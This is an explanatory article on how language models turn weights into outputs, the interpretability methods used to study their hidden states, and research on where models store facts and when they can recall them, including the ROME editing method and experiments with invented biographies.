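# What a language model knows, how it computes, and what it outputs

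## How does a language model turn its weights into an answer?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. During training, a program has the network predict the next word over and over across a vast amount of text, and after each attempt adjusts the network's numbers so that the right word becomes slightly more probable. These numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. Large models have billions or even trillions of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, and they contain whatever the model has stored about the world. To produce an answer, the network combines its weights with the words of the question through a long series of multiplications and additions, and outputs text one small piece at a time.

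Suppose a user asks a model, "Is the Colosseum in the capital of Italy? Answer YES or NO", and the model prints NO. Training may never have stored the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome. Or the parameters may hold that fact, and the model would complete "The Colosseum is in the city of" with *Rome*, but this differently worded question failed to retrieve it. The model may also have retrieved both facts (the Colosseum is in Rome, Rome is the capital of Italy) but combined them incorrectly. Or the network may have reached YES internally, and something in its last layers, or in the choice of the printed word, changed that to NO. The user sees the same output in all four cases, but the remedies differ. More training text about Roman monuments might supply a missing fact, but it probably wouldn't help a model that reached the right answer internally and printed the wrong one.

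### From the question to the next token

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's tokenizer splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out. The model then looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table of parameters with one row per vocabulary entry. Each row is a vector, or list of numbers.

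These vectors go through a stack of layers. Gaperon, a model built on the widely used Llama design, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). Every layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Neither replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an adjustment and adds it:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

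x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Here x is the vector at each token position as it enters the layer, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) is another name for the feed-forward part. The equations leave out normalisation, which rescales the numbers to keep them in a workable range. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream, and they call its value at a particular layer a hidden state, or activation.

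Attention is what moves information from one position to another. It consists of several heads that work side by side. From the hidden state at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying with three matrices of parameters. To update the final position, the head compares that position's query with the key at every position so far, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. If the last token of "Colosseum" gets a weight of 0.7 and "Italy" gets 0.2, the head adds up 0.7 times the value vector at "Colosseum", 0.2 times the one at "Italy", and small amounts from everywhere else. One more matrix converts this sum back to full length, and the layer adds it to the residual stream. No position can draw on a later one. Only the final position therefore has access to the whole question, and the next token comes from there. (The model computes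 a prediction at every other position too, but generation makes no use of those.)

The MLP works on each position separately. Its first matrix compares the hidden state with a large set of patterns, one for each neuron. When a pattern matches well, its neuron's activation is high. The second matrix then adds each neuron's output vector to the stream in proportion to the neuron's activation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) relates this to a key-value memory, in which the pattern is the key and the output vector is the value. In an idealised model, one neuron would match hidden states at "Colosseum" and add a vector that stands for Rome, but most real neurons respond to several inputs that have no obvious connection.

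After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by the unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a logit, a score that can be positive or negative. Because each layer only added to the stream and this multiplication is linear, each logit is a sum, with one term for the original embedding, one for each attention head and one for each MLP (again ignoring normalisation). A good result from some components can therefore be outweighed by the others. Suppose the attention heads together raise YES above NO by 2.5 points and the MLPs subtract 1.5 points from that lead. The logit margin, the difference between the two logits, is then 1.0 in favour of YES. If the MLPs subtracted 3 points instead, NO would have the higher logit, even if every attention head had raised YES relative to NO.

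### From scores to text

Say the logits are 2.0 for YES and 1.0 for NO, and ignore all other tokens. A function called softmax raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

P(YES) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.0) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73

P(NO) = 2.72 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.27

Only the margin counts. Logits of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same two probabilities.

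A decoding rule then picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so it prints YES. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, so it prints NO in about 27 runs out of 100. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes sampling as the more common practice, because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. Developers usually adjust sampling with a temperature, a number by which they divide the logits before the softmax. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 doubles the margin between the two logits and raises the probability of YES to 0.88, while a temperature of 2 halves the margin and lowers the probability to 0.62.

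So the wrong answer in the invented case can occur without any fault inside the network, because the same hidden states and logits can give YES on one run and NO on the next. The user also sees the same YES whether its probability was 0.73 or 0.9999.

The program then appends the chosen token to the question and runs the model again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as

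S_(k+1) = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where S_k is the text after k steps, M is one run of the model (including the choice of a token), and ⊕ means "append". It goes on until the model produces a token that marks the end. A bad draw can do lasting damage here, because an early NO becomes part of the input from which every later token follows.

The loop also lets the model do more work than one run allows. Each run has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. But the model can first print "The Colosseum is in Rome", and later runs can start from that sentence. Intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds and, in each interval, can read a whiteboard and add one word to it. The person might do several calculations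 in their head and write down only the last result. Similarly, a trace can help a model reach an answer without recording everything that led to it.

### What stays, what vanishes and what the user sees

A model's parameters stay the same from one question to the next, until someone trains or edits the model further. A prompt does not change them. Jurafsky and Martin note that worked examples in a prompt may improve the model's performance, but they change only the context and the activations.

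During a run, a model computes hidden states from its parameters and the text so far, so rewording a question changes them. To output one token after a 20-token question, a model of Gaperon's size computes about 2.6 million numbers (32 layers × 4,096 dimensions × 20 tokens), counting only the residual stream at the end of each layer. The software that runs the model usually caches some intermediate results, the keys and values of earlier positions. This saves time but adds no information, since the model could recompute them from the text.

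A user of a chat program sees only the text. As Levy and colleagues stress, the text is also the only thing that carries information from one run to the next. To tell the four failures apart, one has to either vary the question and compare the answers or examine the model's hidden states, which researchers can access for models whose weights are public.

### Tools for reading and changing hidden states

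Some tools only record hidden states and look for patterns in them, which supports claims of correlation, such as that a hidden state varies with a particular property. Other tools change something inside the network and compare the outputs, which supports claims about cause. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of such methods (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), lists the logit lens as correlational. It rates the causal strength of probing as weak and that of patching and ablation as strong, though patching and ablation require much more computing.

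A *linear probe* is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on hidden states. To test whether a model's hidden states carry the information that a landmark is in Italy, researchers could run the model on several hundred sentences about landmarks, save the hidden state at one layer and position for each sentence, and label it "Italy" or "elsewhere". The probe learns a weight for each of the hidden state's 4,096 numbers so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. If the probe also does well on new sentences, the property is decodable from that layer. However, the probe may have learned the task itself from the labels and so reveal little about the model, so researchers train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does. Even a very accurate probe shows only a correlation, not that the model uses the information.

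The *logit lens* needs no training. It applies the model's own final step, normalisation and unembedding, to a hidden state from a middle layer to show which tokens would rank highest if all the later layers were skipped. In the invented case, the top token might be YES at layer 25 and NO at layer 32. That would be consistent with later layers overriding a correct result, but it wouldn't prove it. The method assumes that middle layers represent information in the same form as the last layer, which isn't always true. A variant, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer to reduce this problem. A hidden state can also hold information that later layers use but that never appears among the top tokens.

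Probes and output probabilities both produce scores, which researchers often grade by *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For medical tests, Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen patient without it. With language models, the two groups are often right and wrong answers. Suppose a score gives two right answers 0.9 and 0.4, and three wrong answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer (the exception is 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score unrelated to correctness would average 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. Halving all the scores would not change the AUC, because only their order matters. A high AUC is evidence that the score correlates with correctness.

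*Patching* copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its hidden states, then run it on the Colosseum prompt, for which it predicts *Rome*. They then rerun the Colosseum prompt, replacing the hidden state at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the prediction changes to *Paris*, that single state was sufficient to cause the change in this context. Researchers can also measure effects too small to change the predicted word. If the patch reduces the margin of *Rome* over *Paris* from 3.0 to 1.0, its effect is −2.0, even though the model still predicts *Rome*. In one demonstration with a similar pair of prompts, the state that changed *Rome* to *Paris* came from layer 20, at the token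 "Tower". The logit lens ranked *France* first and *Paris* third for that state, so the top token of a lens is a poor guide to what a state will do. Patching results also depend on the pair of prompts, the place and the measure. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats the usual advice to treat them as evidence of a causal contribution under one setup, not as a full account of the model's algorithm.

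*Ablation* removes the contribution of a component, such as an attention head or an MLP. Researchers replace the component's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and see how the answer changes. This tests whether the component is necessary for a result, whereas patching tests whether a state is enough to produce it. The results can mislead. Zeros may put the network in a condition that never occurs in normal use, so that the answer breaks for reasons unrelated to the component's job. If the answer survives, other components may have compensated for the loss, an effect called self-repair.

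*Steering* adds a direction to the hidden state during a run:

x → x + αv

The vector v is often the average hidden state over prompts with some property, such as truthful statements, minus the average over prompts without it. It can also be a direction found by a linear probe. The number α sets the strength of the steering. If the output changes as expected, moving the state along v caused the change, which a probe alone cannot show. But v may mix several properties, and a large α can push the state well outside its normal range. Steering is therefore good evidence that a direction can influence an answer, but weaker evidence that the model normally relies on it.

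## What does it mean to separate knowledge, computation and output?

Anyone who says that a model stored a fact but failed to retrieve it, or reached the right answer but printed the wrong one, assumes that knowledge, computation and output are separate. Some frameworks separate them by distinguishing an ability from its use, others by distinguishing different descriptions of the same process, and others by dividing the process into steps. Confusing these approaches leads to mistakes, because only steps happen in a particular order.

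### An ability and its use

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, their use of it. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim". The same speaker may get lost in "The cat that the dog that the boy owned chased ran off" because it strains working memory, even though they know every rule of grammar in it. But an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin lacks knowledge of the language.

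*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, a 2020 paper by the psychologist Chaz Firestone, extends the distinction between performance and competence to machines. Firestone argues that researchers should rule out obstacles to expressing an ability before they conclude from a failure that a system lacks it. He draws on studies of infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one that rests on a surface, so poor motor control may explain the dropping. Removing an obstacle can also confirm a deficit. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned the syntax.

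Firestone draws three rules for fair comparison from experiments on image recognition. Researchers can give the machine a human limitation. Tiny changes to a picture that people don't notice often fool an image classifier, but when the classifier's input was passed through a model of the human retina, the changes that still fooled it also misled people. Researchers can also give people the machine's limitation. Some classifiers label what looks like visual noise as a crossword puzzle, and people who had to choose from the classifier's own labels picked the same label more often than chance. Or researchers can fit the task to each system, for example by testing a network on image patches selected for networks rather than for people.

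Nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when they judged whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Firestone could find no obstacle that explained the failure and concluded that the difference between the networks and people was deep.

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) adapt the distinction to language models. To avoid borrowing a human notion of knowledge, they define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard under fair testing conditions. They describe three ways a competent model can fail.

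A test may require abilities beyond the knowledge it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and had them reply with 1 or 2. They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences, without asking the question. The two methods gave different results, and comparing probabilities often gave better ones. A model can thus give the grammatical sentence a higher probability and still fail to choose it when asked.

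The model may also have too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf ran an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before it answers. This model had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who was making lamps out of glow sticks and jars and needed larger jars. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks".

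Finally, another mechanism in the network may interfere. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The network developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept causing errors on new sums until further training removed the memorised answers. Millière and Rathkopf argue that such a method is a competence even though it is easily disturbed, because researchers can isolate the general circuit and show that it works.

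This separation depends on deciding which parts of a task are outside the ability being tested, and people disagree about that. Language models do well on letter analogies such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models do badly. Both sides accept the drop in accuracy but disagree about whether counting is part of the ability being tested.

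The distinction between competence and performance also has no place for the steps between an ability and the resulting behaviour. If a model retrieves both facts about the Colosseum but combines them incorrectly, the distinction doesn't settle whether that is a lack of competence or a failure of performance.

### Three descriptions of one process

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, a chapter of his book on vision, asked what it takes to understand any machine that processes information. He gave three levels:

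- *Computational theory*: what the machine computes, and why that is the right thing to compute.
- *Representation and algorithm*: how it represents its input and output, and by what procedure it turns one into the other.
- *Hardware implementation*: how something physical carries out that procedure.

A cash register adds prices. Addition suits shopping partly because the total should not depend on the order of the items. The register might represent prices as decimal digits and add them column by column, carrying where necessary. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm, with neurons in place of wires and transistors. Two of Marr's contemporaries even used Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to build a machine that plays the standard unbeatable strategy for tic-tac-toe.

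*The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) stresses that Marr's levels are levels of analysis, which offer three perspectives on one mechanism. They are not stages that a signal passes through. While a cash register adds 2 and 3, all three descriptions are true of it at once.

The same goes for the Colosseum question. At the computational level, the model maps a question to a probable next token. At the level of the algorithm, it might find the city the Colosseum is in, find the capital of Italy and compare the two. At the level of implementation, certain attention heads and MLPs change the residual stream by certain amounts. It makes sense to ask whether an error arose before or after layer 20, but much less sense to ask whether it arose before or after the algorithm, because a faulty comparison and a faulty attention head may be the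 same fault described at two levels.

The levels help in choosing an explanation. Marr held that they are only loosely connected, so explaining some phenomena depends more on one level than another. For example, the afterimage that follows a look at a light bulb is explained mainly by the eye's physical mechanisms. But when a line drawing of a cube seems to flip between two orientations, few people would accept an explanation that didn't mention that the drawing can represent two different cubes.

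*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of model errors that need explaining at the computational level. When GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and only 17% of the time if the answer was 29. Counting 29 letters is no harder than counting 30, but training rewards predicting likely text, and 30 presumably occurs more often in ordinary writing. This explains why errors should favour common numbers, but it doesn't identify any component that produces them.

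Marr compared his distinction between *what* a system computes and *how* it does so to Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, and some later authors equate competence with Marr's computational level. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a post on a philosophy blog, objects that Marr's top level specifies only which output goes with which input, whereas Chomsky's competence includes idealised rules for producing the output. The post also argues that algorithm and implementation can't be neatly separated, because a machine's components determine which procedures it can run.

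That second objection matters more for language models, because nobody wrote down the algorithm in advance. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur the line between the two levels. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out that before any interpretation, we can only call the hidden states the representations and the model's whole run the algorithm, which explains nothing. They therefore divide the research into the question of which properties a model's internal states represent and the question of which operations the model performs on them. This comes closer to separating knowledge from computation, but both questions fall within Marr's middle level.

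### Seven stores and five operations

*Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) offers a division into steps. It describes a language model as a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, with seven tapes. The tapes are a bookkeeping device for separating the things a researcher might inspect or change. For example, a model might be asked how many times the letter *s* occurs in "Colosseum" and print 3 instead of 2.

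| Store | What it holds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw input | The characters of the prompt | The question as the user typed it |
| 2. Token history | The prompt's tokens and every token generated so far | The tokens of the question, then of the answer |
| 3. Codec | The tokenisation rules, the vocabulary and the map back to text | The rule that cuts "Colosseum" into pieces |
| 4. Model specification | The architecture, parameters, number format and fixed settings | Whatever the weights hold about spelling |
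| 5. Work state | Hidden states, temporary values and any cache | A partial count, if the model forms one |
| 6. Scores and selection | The logits or probabilities, the state of the decoding rule and the chosen token | The scores of "2" and "3" |
| 7. Rendered output | The generated tokens as readable text | The printed "3" |

Five operations, the usual steps in generating text, connect the stores. *Tokenise* fills store 2 from store 1, *forward* fills stores 5 and 6 from store 2, *select* picks a token from store 6, *append* adds it to store 2, and *render* writes store 7. The last four repeat until the answer ends. A reasoning trace therefore affects the rest of an answer through store 2, and store 7 is only a copy for the user.

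The scheme can distinguish a bad random draw (*select*) from bad scores (*forward*), but not the different errors that happen inside *forward*, such as a failure to retrieve a fact, a wrong combination of two facts, or a late layer that overrides a correct result. Boman says that the partition is not unique and that one could, for instance, split the work state by layer.

To connect an error with a stage, Boman proposes a measure called stage sensitivity. Researchers change the contents of one store, or the operation attached to it, let the rest of the process run, and compare error rates over a set of questions:

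Δ = baseline error − error after the intervention

A system is sensitive to the intervention if Δ is not zero. The intervention reduced the error if Δ is positive and increased it if Δ is negative.

In an invented example, a model answers 100 letter-counting questions and gets 40 wrong, an error of 0.40. Researchers then insert the correct spelling of each word, such as "C, o, l, o, s, s, e, u, m", into the token history before the answer. The error falls to 0.10, so Δ = 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. In a separate test, they only change the decoding rule from random sampling to greedy decoding. The error falls to 0.38, so Δ = 0.40 − 0.38 = 0.02.

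Spelling out the words may have helped because the model didn't know how to spell them. But it would also have helped if the weights held the spellings and the model failed to retrieve them when given the question, or if the model retrieved them but couldn't count the letters within one run. The insertion changes the token history, which changes every later hidden state, score and printed word. Boman therefore limits the conclusion to sensitivity under a specified intervention, and warns that a positive Δ does not show a unique root cause.

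The values of Δ are also not shares of the total error, because they can add up to more than it. Suppose that patching a hidden state lowers the error rate from 0.40 to 0.15, so that Δ = 0.25. Adding the 0.30 from the spelling-out gives 0.55, which is more than the original 0.40. If neither intervention caused new errors, the two must have corrected at least 15 of the same answers among the 100 questions. A small Δ can also be misleading. The 0.02 for decoding could mean two corrected answers, or twelve corrected answers and ten new errors. It could also be chance, because with 100 questions each error rate has a standard error of about 0.05. Boman asks for repeated samples or controlled random seeds whenever decoding is random.

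Better controls would narrow the possible explanations. Boman suggests comparing a correct trace with a slightly corrupted one and with an irrelevant one of the same length. If 20 tokens of irrelevant text lowered the invented error almost as much as the spelling-out did, the extra computation would explain the improvement better than the letters would.

Boman also shows that a tokeniser can preserve the information needed to count letters. If the four tokens of "Colosseum" were "Col", "os", "se" and "um", the number of *s*'s would be 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. A model could in principle store a letter count for every token in its vocabulary and add up the counts for the tokens in a word, but the example doesn't establish whether any trained model does this. Boman reports no experiments, though some are under way. The scheme therefore offers a way to test claims about errors but doesn't yet provide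 evidence about where they arise.

### What "the model knows" can mean

None of Boman's seven stores is called "knowledge." The obvious place to look for it is the parameters, but nobody can read a fact off a list of several billion numbers. Researchers instead infer what a model knows from at least three kinds of readout.

Under the most lenient definition of knowledge, a model knows a fact if it can produce it in some context. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) traces this usage to Petroni and colleagues, who in 2019 counted a fact as known if a model correctly completed a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". Many later researchers adopted the test. But models can give inconsistent answers to sentences that mean the same thing, so a stricter definition could require a correct answer in every phrasing. An even stricter one could require the model to know related facts as well. For example,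 to know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami, it might also have to know that he lives in Miami. In the paper's survey, philosophers and computer scientists preferred different definitions.

The remaining kind of readout bypasses the output and tests whether a probe or a lens can find the fact in the hidden states. *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, a page on the personal website Oliver's Notes, lists several reasons why the result can disagree with what the model prints. A later attention head may lower the score of the right token. The model may never convert the information into the form that the unembedding matrix reads. It may spread its probability over several correct phrasings, so that each has a low probability. Training to refuse certain requests may also divert the output. All four produce the same gap between readout and output, and only an intervention can distinguish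 them.

Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with *Rome*, answers seven out of ten differently worded questions correctly, and has hidden states from which a linear probe reads *Rome* every time. The model knows where the Colosseum is by the completion test and by the probe, but not if knowing requires answering every phrasing correctly. No further measurement would show which verdict is right, because the three tests measure different things. Oliver's Notes concludes that "the model knows X" is relative to a readout, and that a claim about a model's capability has to state whether it rests on the output or on the internal states.

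Whether a probe can read something from a model depends on the probe. Davies and Khakzar explain that a linear probe misses information that a model encodes nonlinearly, while a more powerful probe is more likely to learn the task itself. A sufficiently powerful probe can therefore make almost any system appear knowledgeable. In their extreme example, researchers attach a language model to a fixed image encoder and train the language model to write captions. The language model is formally a probe of the encoder, but nobody would conclude that the encoder can write English.

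Millière and Rathkopf maintain that Hu and Frank's comparison of probabilities is a fairer test of grammar than a question about grammar. If so, readouts are not all equally good, and a model may have an ability that a poor test misses. This seems right, and someone who believes in competence could use it to resist the previous conclusion. But it supports naming the readout, because one can argue that a test is fair only after saying which test it was. Researchers who study recall therefore build the readout into their definitions. They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like its training text, and as recalled if the model can answer a question about it in a different context. The score for hidden knowledge likewise compares two named readouts, one from hidden states and one from output probabilities.

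### Knowledge and computation in the same weights

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, divide the subject differently, into three tiers of understanding. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and the tiers differ in what a model's internal mechanisms connect.

*Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of one thing. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, researchers found a "feature" (a direction in the hidden states) for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, so the feature could influence the output. *State-of-the-world understanding* links features into facts, for example by connecting Michael Jordan to basketball.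 *Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a compact rule that generates them.

These tiers cut across the line between knowledge and computation, and they are not steps in producing an answer. The modular addition network first memorised the sum of two particular numbers and later calculated it with a general method. By then, its knowledge of addition was a computation. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that higher mechanisms coexist with lower ones, so it is better to ask which mechanism handles a given task than which tier a model has reached.

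Their account of the network supports a more basic objection, which is that a transformer has no separate memory and processor. In an ordinary computer, a disk holds the data and a processor works on it. But suppose a neuron in an idealised MLP adds a vector for Rome whenever it matches "Colosseum". The weights in that vector store the fact, and they are also used in the multiplication that produces the next hidden state, so looking up the fact and computing with it are a single operation. Attention heads can also add stored information while they move information between positions, and one component can perform several operations at once. If we can't divide the weights into memory and processor, "knowledge" and "computation" may be only two descriptions of the same numbers.

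The objection is right about the parts of the network. But Marr's levels are also descriptions, and they still help explain why a machine behaves as it does. The objection does change the evidence that a claim needs. Scores and selection are separated by a real interface, because the software passes a list of logits to the decoding rule, and researchers can change the rule while keeping the list fixed. No such interface exists between recall and reasoning, or probably between the knowledge, plan and execution of a procedure. A claim that an error arose in recall therefore has to rest on how the model responds to a change, such as whether it answers correctly once the prompt supplies the missing fact.

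## Which stored facts can a model recall?

Saying that a model failed to recall a fact requires evidence that its parameters store that fact. Researchers first looked for this evidence inside the network by trying to find and rewrite the weights that store a particular fact. More recent work mostly compares a model's answers under different conditions, which reveals more about when the model can use a fact than about where the fact is stored.

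### Looking for the weights that hold a fact

MLPs contain about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the MLP's key-value memory as

MLP(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where K holds the keys, V holds the values, and f sets negative matches to zero. They then examined the keys and values of a trained 16-layer model. For 160 of its 65,536 keys, they found the 25 training passages that matched best and had graduate students look for patterns. Every key had at least one. A key in the first layer matched passages ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer matched passages about television shows. To read the values, the researchers converted them into scores for tokens, much as the logit lens does with hidden states. In the upper layers, a value's top token was the actual next word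 of its key's best-matching passage in up to 3.5% of cases. That is a low rate, though chance would give 0.0004%.

These results don't support the idea that each fact is stored in a single neuron. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token didn't match the top token of any single neuron.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for whole facts with a form of patching called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model predicts *Seattle*. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", and the prediction usually fails. In the last run they keep the noise but restore one hidden state from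 the clean run. The effect of that state is

effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that middle-layer MLPs look up a subject's properties at the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

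They tested this proposal by editing weights. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the second matrix W of a single MLP. The aim is that the key k* for "Space Needle" should produce a new value v*, which the researchers choose so that the model prints *Paris*:

W_new = W + (v* − W k*) · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)

C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. Multiplying W_new by k* gives exactly v*, because the denominator cancels. For any other key k, the output changes in proportion to (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, which is small if k and k* have little in common. On a standard test with 10,000 facts, edited copies of GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

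If tracing locates a fact, editing should work best where tracing finds it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits that model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

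ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The choice of layer probably explained so much of that variation because the last layer did badly. But the nearly uniform success is a problem for the original argument. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough vector from a layer that never held the fact can outweigh the layers that do hold it, and a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer.

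### Storage and editing since then

The claim about MLPs has held up only in part. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models. In GPT and Llama models, early MLPs again had the largest effects. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers had larger effects than early MLPs. The evidence for attention is somewhat mixed. When they kept those attention layers in their corrupted state, the tracing effect hardly fell. They judged this intervention too weak and instead set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero, and those results did support a role for attention.

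Researchers can run a cleaner test in small networks built for the purpose. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), they put an MLP with a known set of facts into a one-layer transformer, trained the transformer to use it, and then swapped in an MLP with different facts. The transformer gave the new answers, so it must have been looking them up in the MLP and not in its attention weights, but this worked only with some changes to the usual design. The result shows that a transformer *can* use an MLP as a replaceable store, not that large models do. According to *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), keeping each fact in its own neuron wastes capacity, which is a reason to expect facts to be spread across neurons.

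Editing has worked less well. ROME's early tests mostly checked the edited sentence and simple paraphrases of it. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports much lower scores when the researchers reversed the statement or used a synonym, and describes the results as "at-times brittle patterns of token expression". In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues edited models to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with *English* instead of *French*, then added "not" to the prompt. The edited models still confidently printed *English*. All nine editing methods failed in this way on all four datasets. The edited models also did much worse when they had to judge whether the new fact was true or false, though this required only the edited fact. Liu and colleagues suspect that the edits only link a name to a word, and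 so resemble the tiny changes that fool image classifiers.

Repeated edits cause further problems. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) applied edits one after another and tested the models on ordinary question answering, and the editing methods failed badly. In October 2026, *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* still called generalisation "far from satisfactory".

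These results undermine the use of edits as evidence about where training stores facts. They don't prove that training stores facts outside the MLPs, because an editing method could write to the right place and still write something quite unlike what training would have left there. They also give a first example of a model having an answer in its weights without being able to use it reliably, since the edited models can complete one sentence about Darrieux but fail on the most closely related sentences. The next question is whether ordinary training can leave facts in that condition too.

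### Facts that a model can recite but not recall

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) tested which stored facts a model can recall by using invented people, because with real people it is hard to be sure whether an answer came from a biography or from the same question in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li made up 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They wrote a six-sentence biography of each person and trained small GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on the biographies alone. They then trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?") and tested them on questions about the other half.

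When each person had one biography, with the attributes always in the same order, the models learned the texts almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. Yet they correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always followed directly after the name. Larger models and more training didn't help, even with 682 million parameters and 1,350 passes over the biographies.

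The researchers then wrote five biographies of each person, giving the same facts in different wording and with the sentences in random order. Accuracy rose to 96.6%. It was 41% when the five biographies differed only in wording and 70% when they differed only in the order of their six sentences, so both kinds of variety matter.

To investigate why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a nearly linear probe to read each attribute from the last layer's hidden states at several points in a biography. In the model that had seen one biography per person, a probe for the employer was about 2% accurate until the token just before the employer's name, where it reached nearly 100%. This model had apparently learned something like "the person born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, who studied communications at MIT, works at Meta". A question that gives only the person's name leaves out those other details. In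 the model that had seen five shuffled biographies per person, probes could read all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them. When the input was only a person's name, probe accuracy closely tracked answer accuracy across the training sets. The probe results are correlational, but the researchers controlled the training data, so the effect of varied wording on recall is causal.

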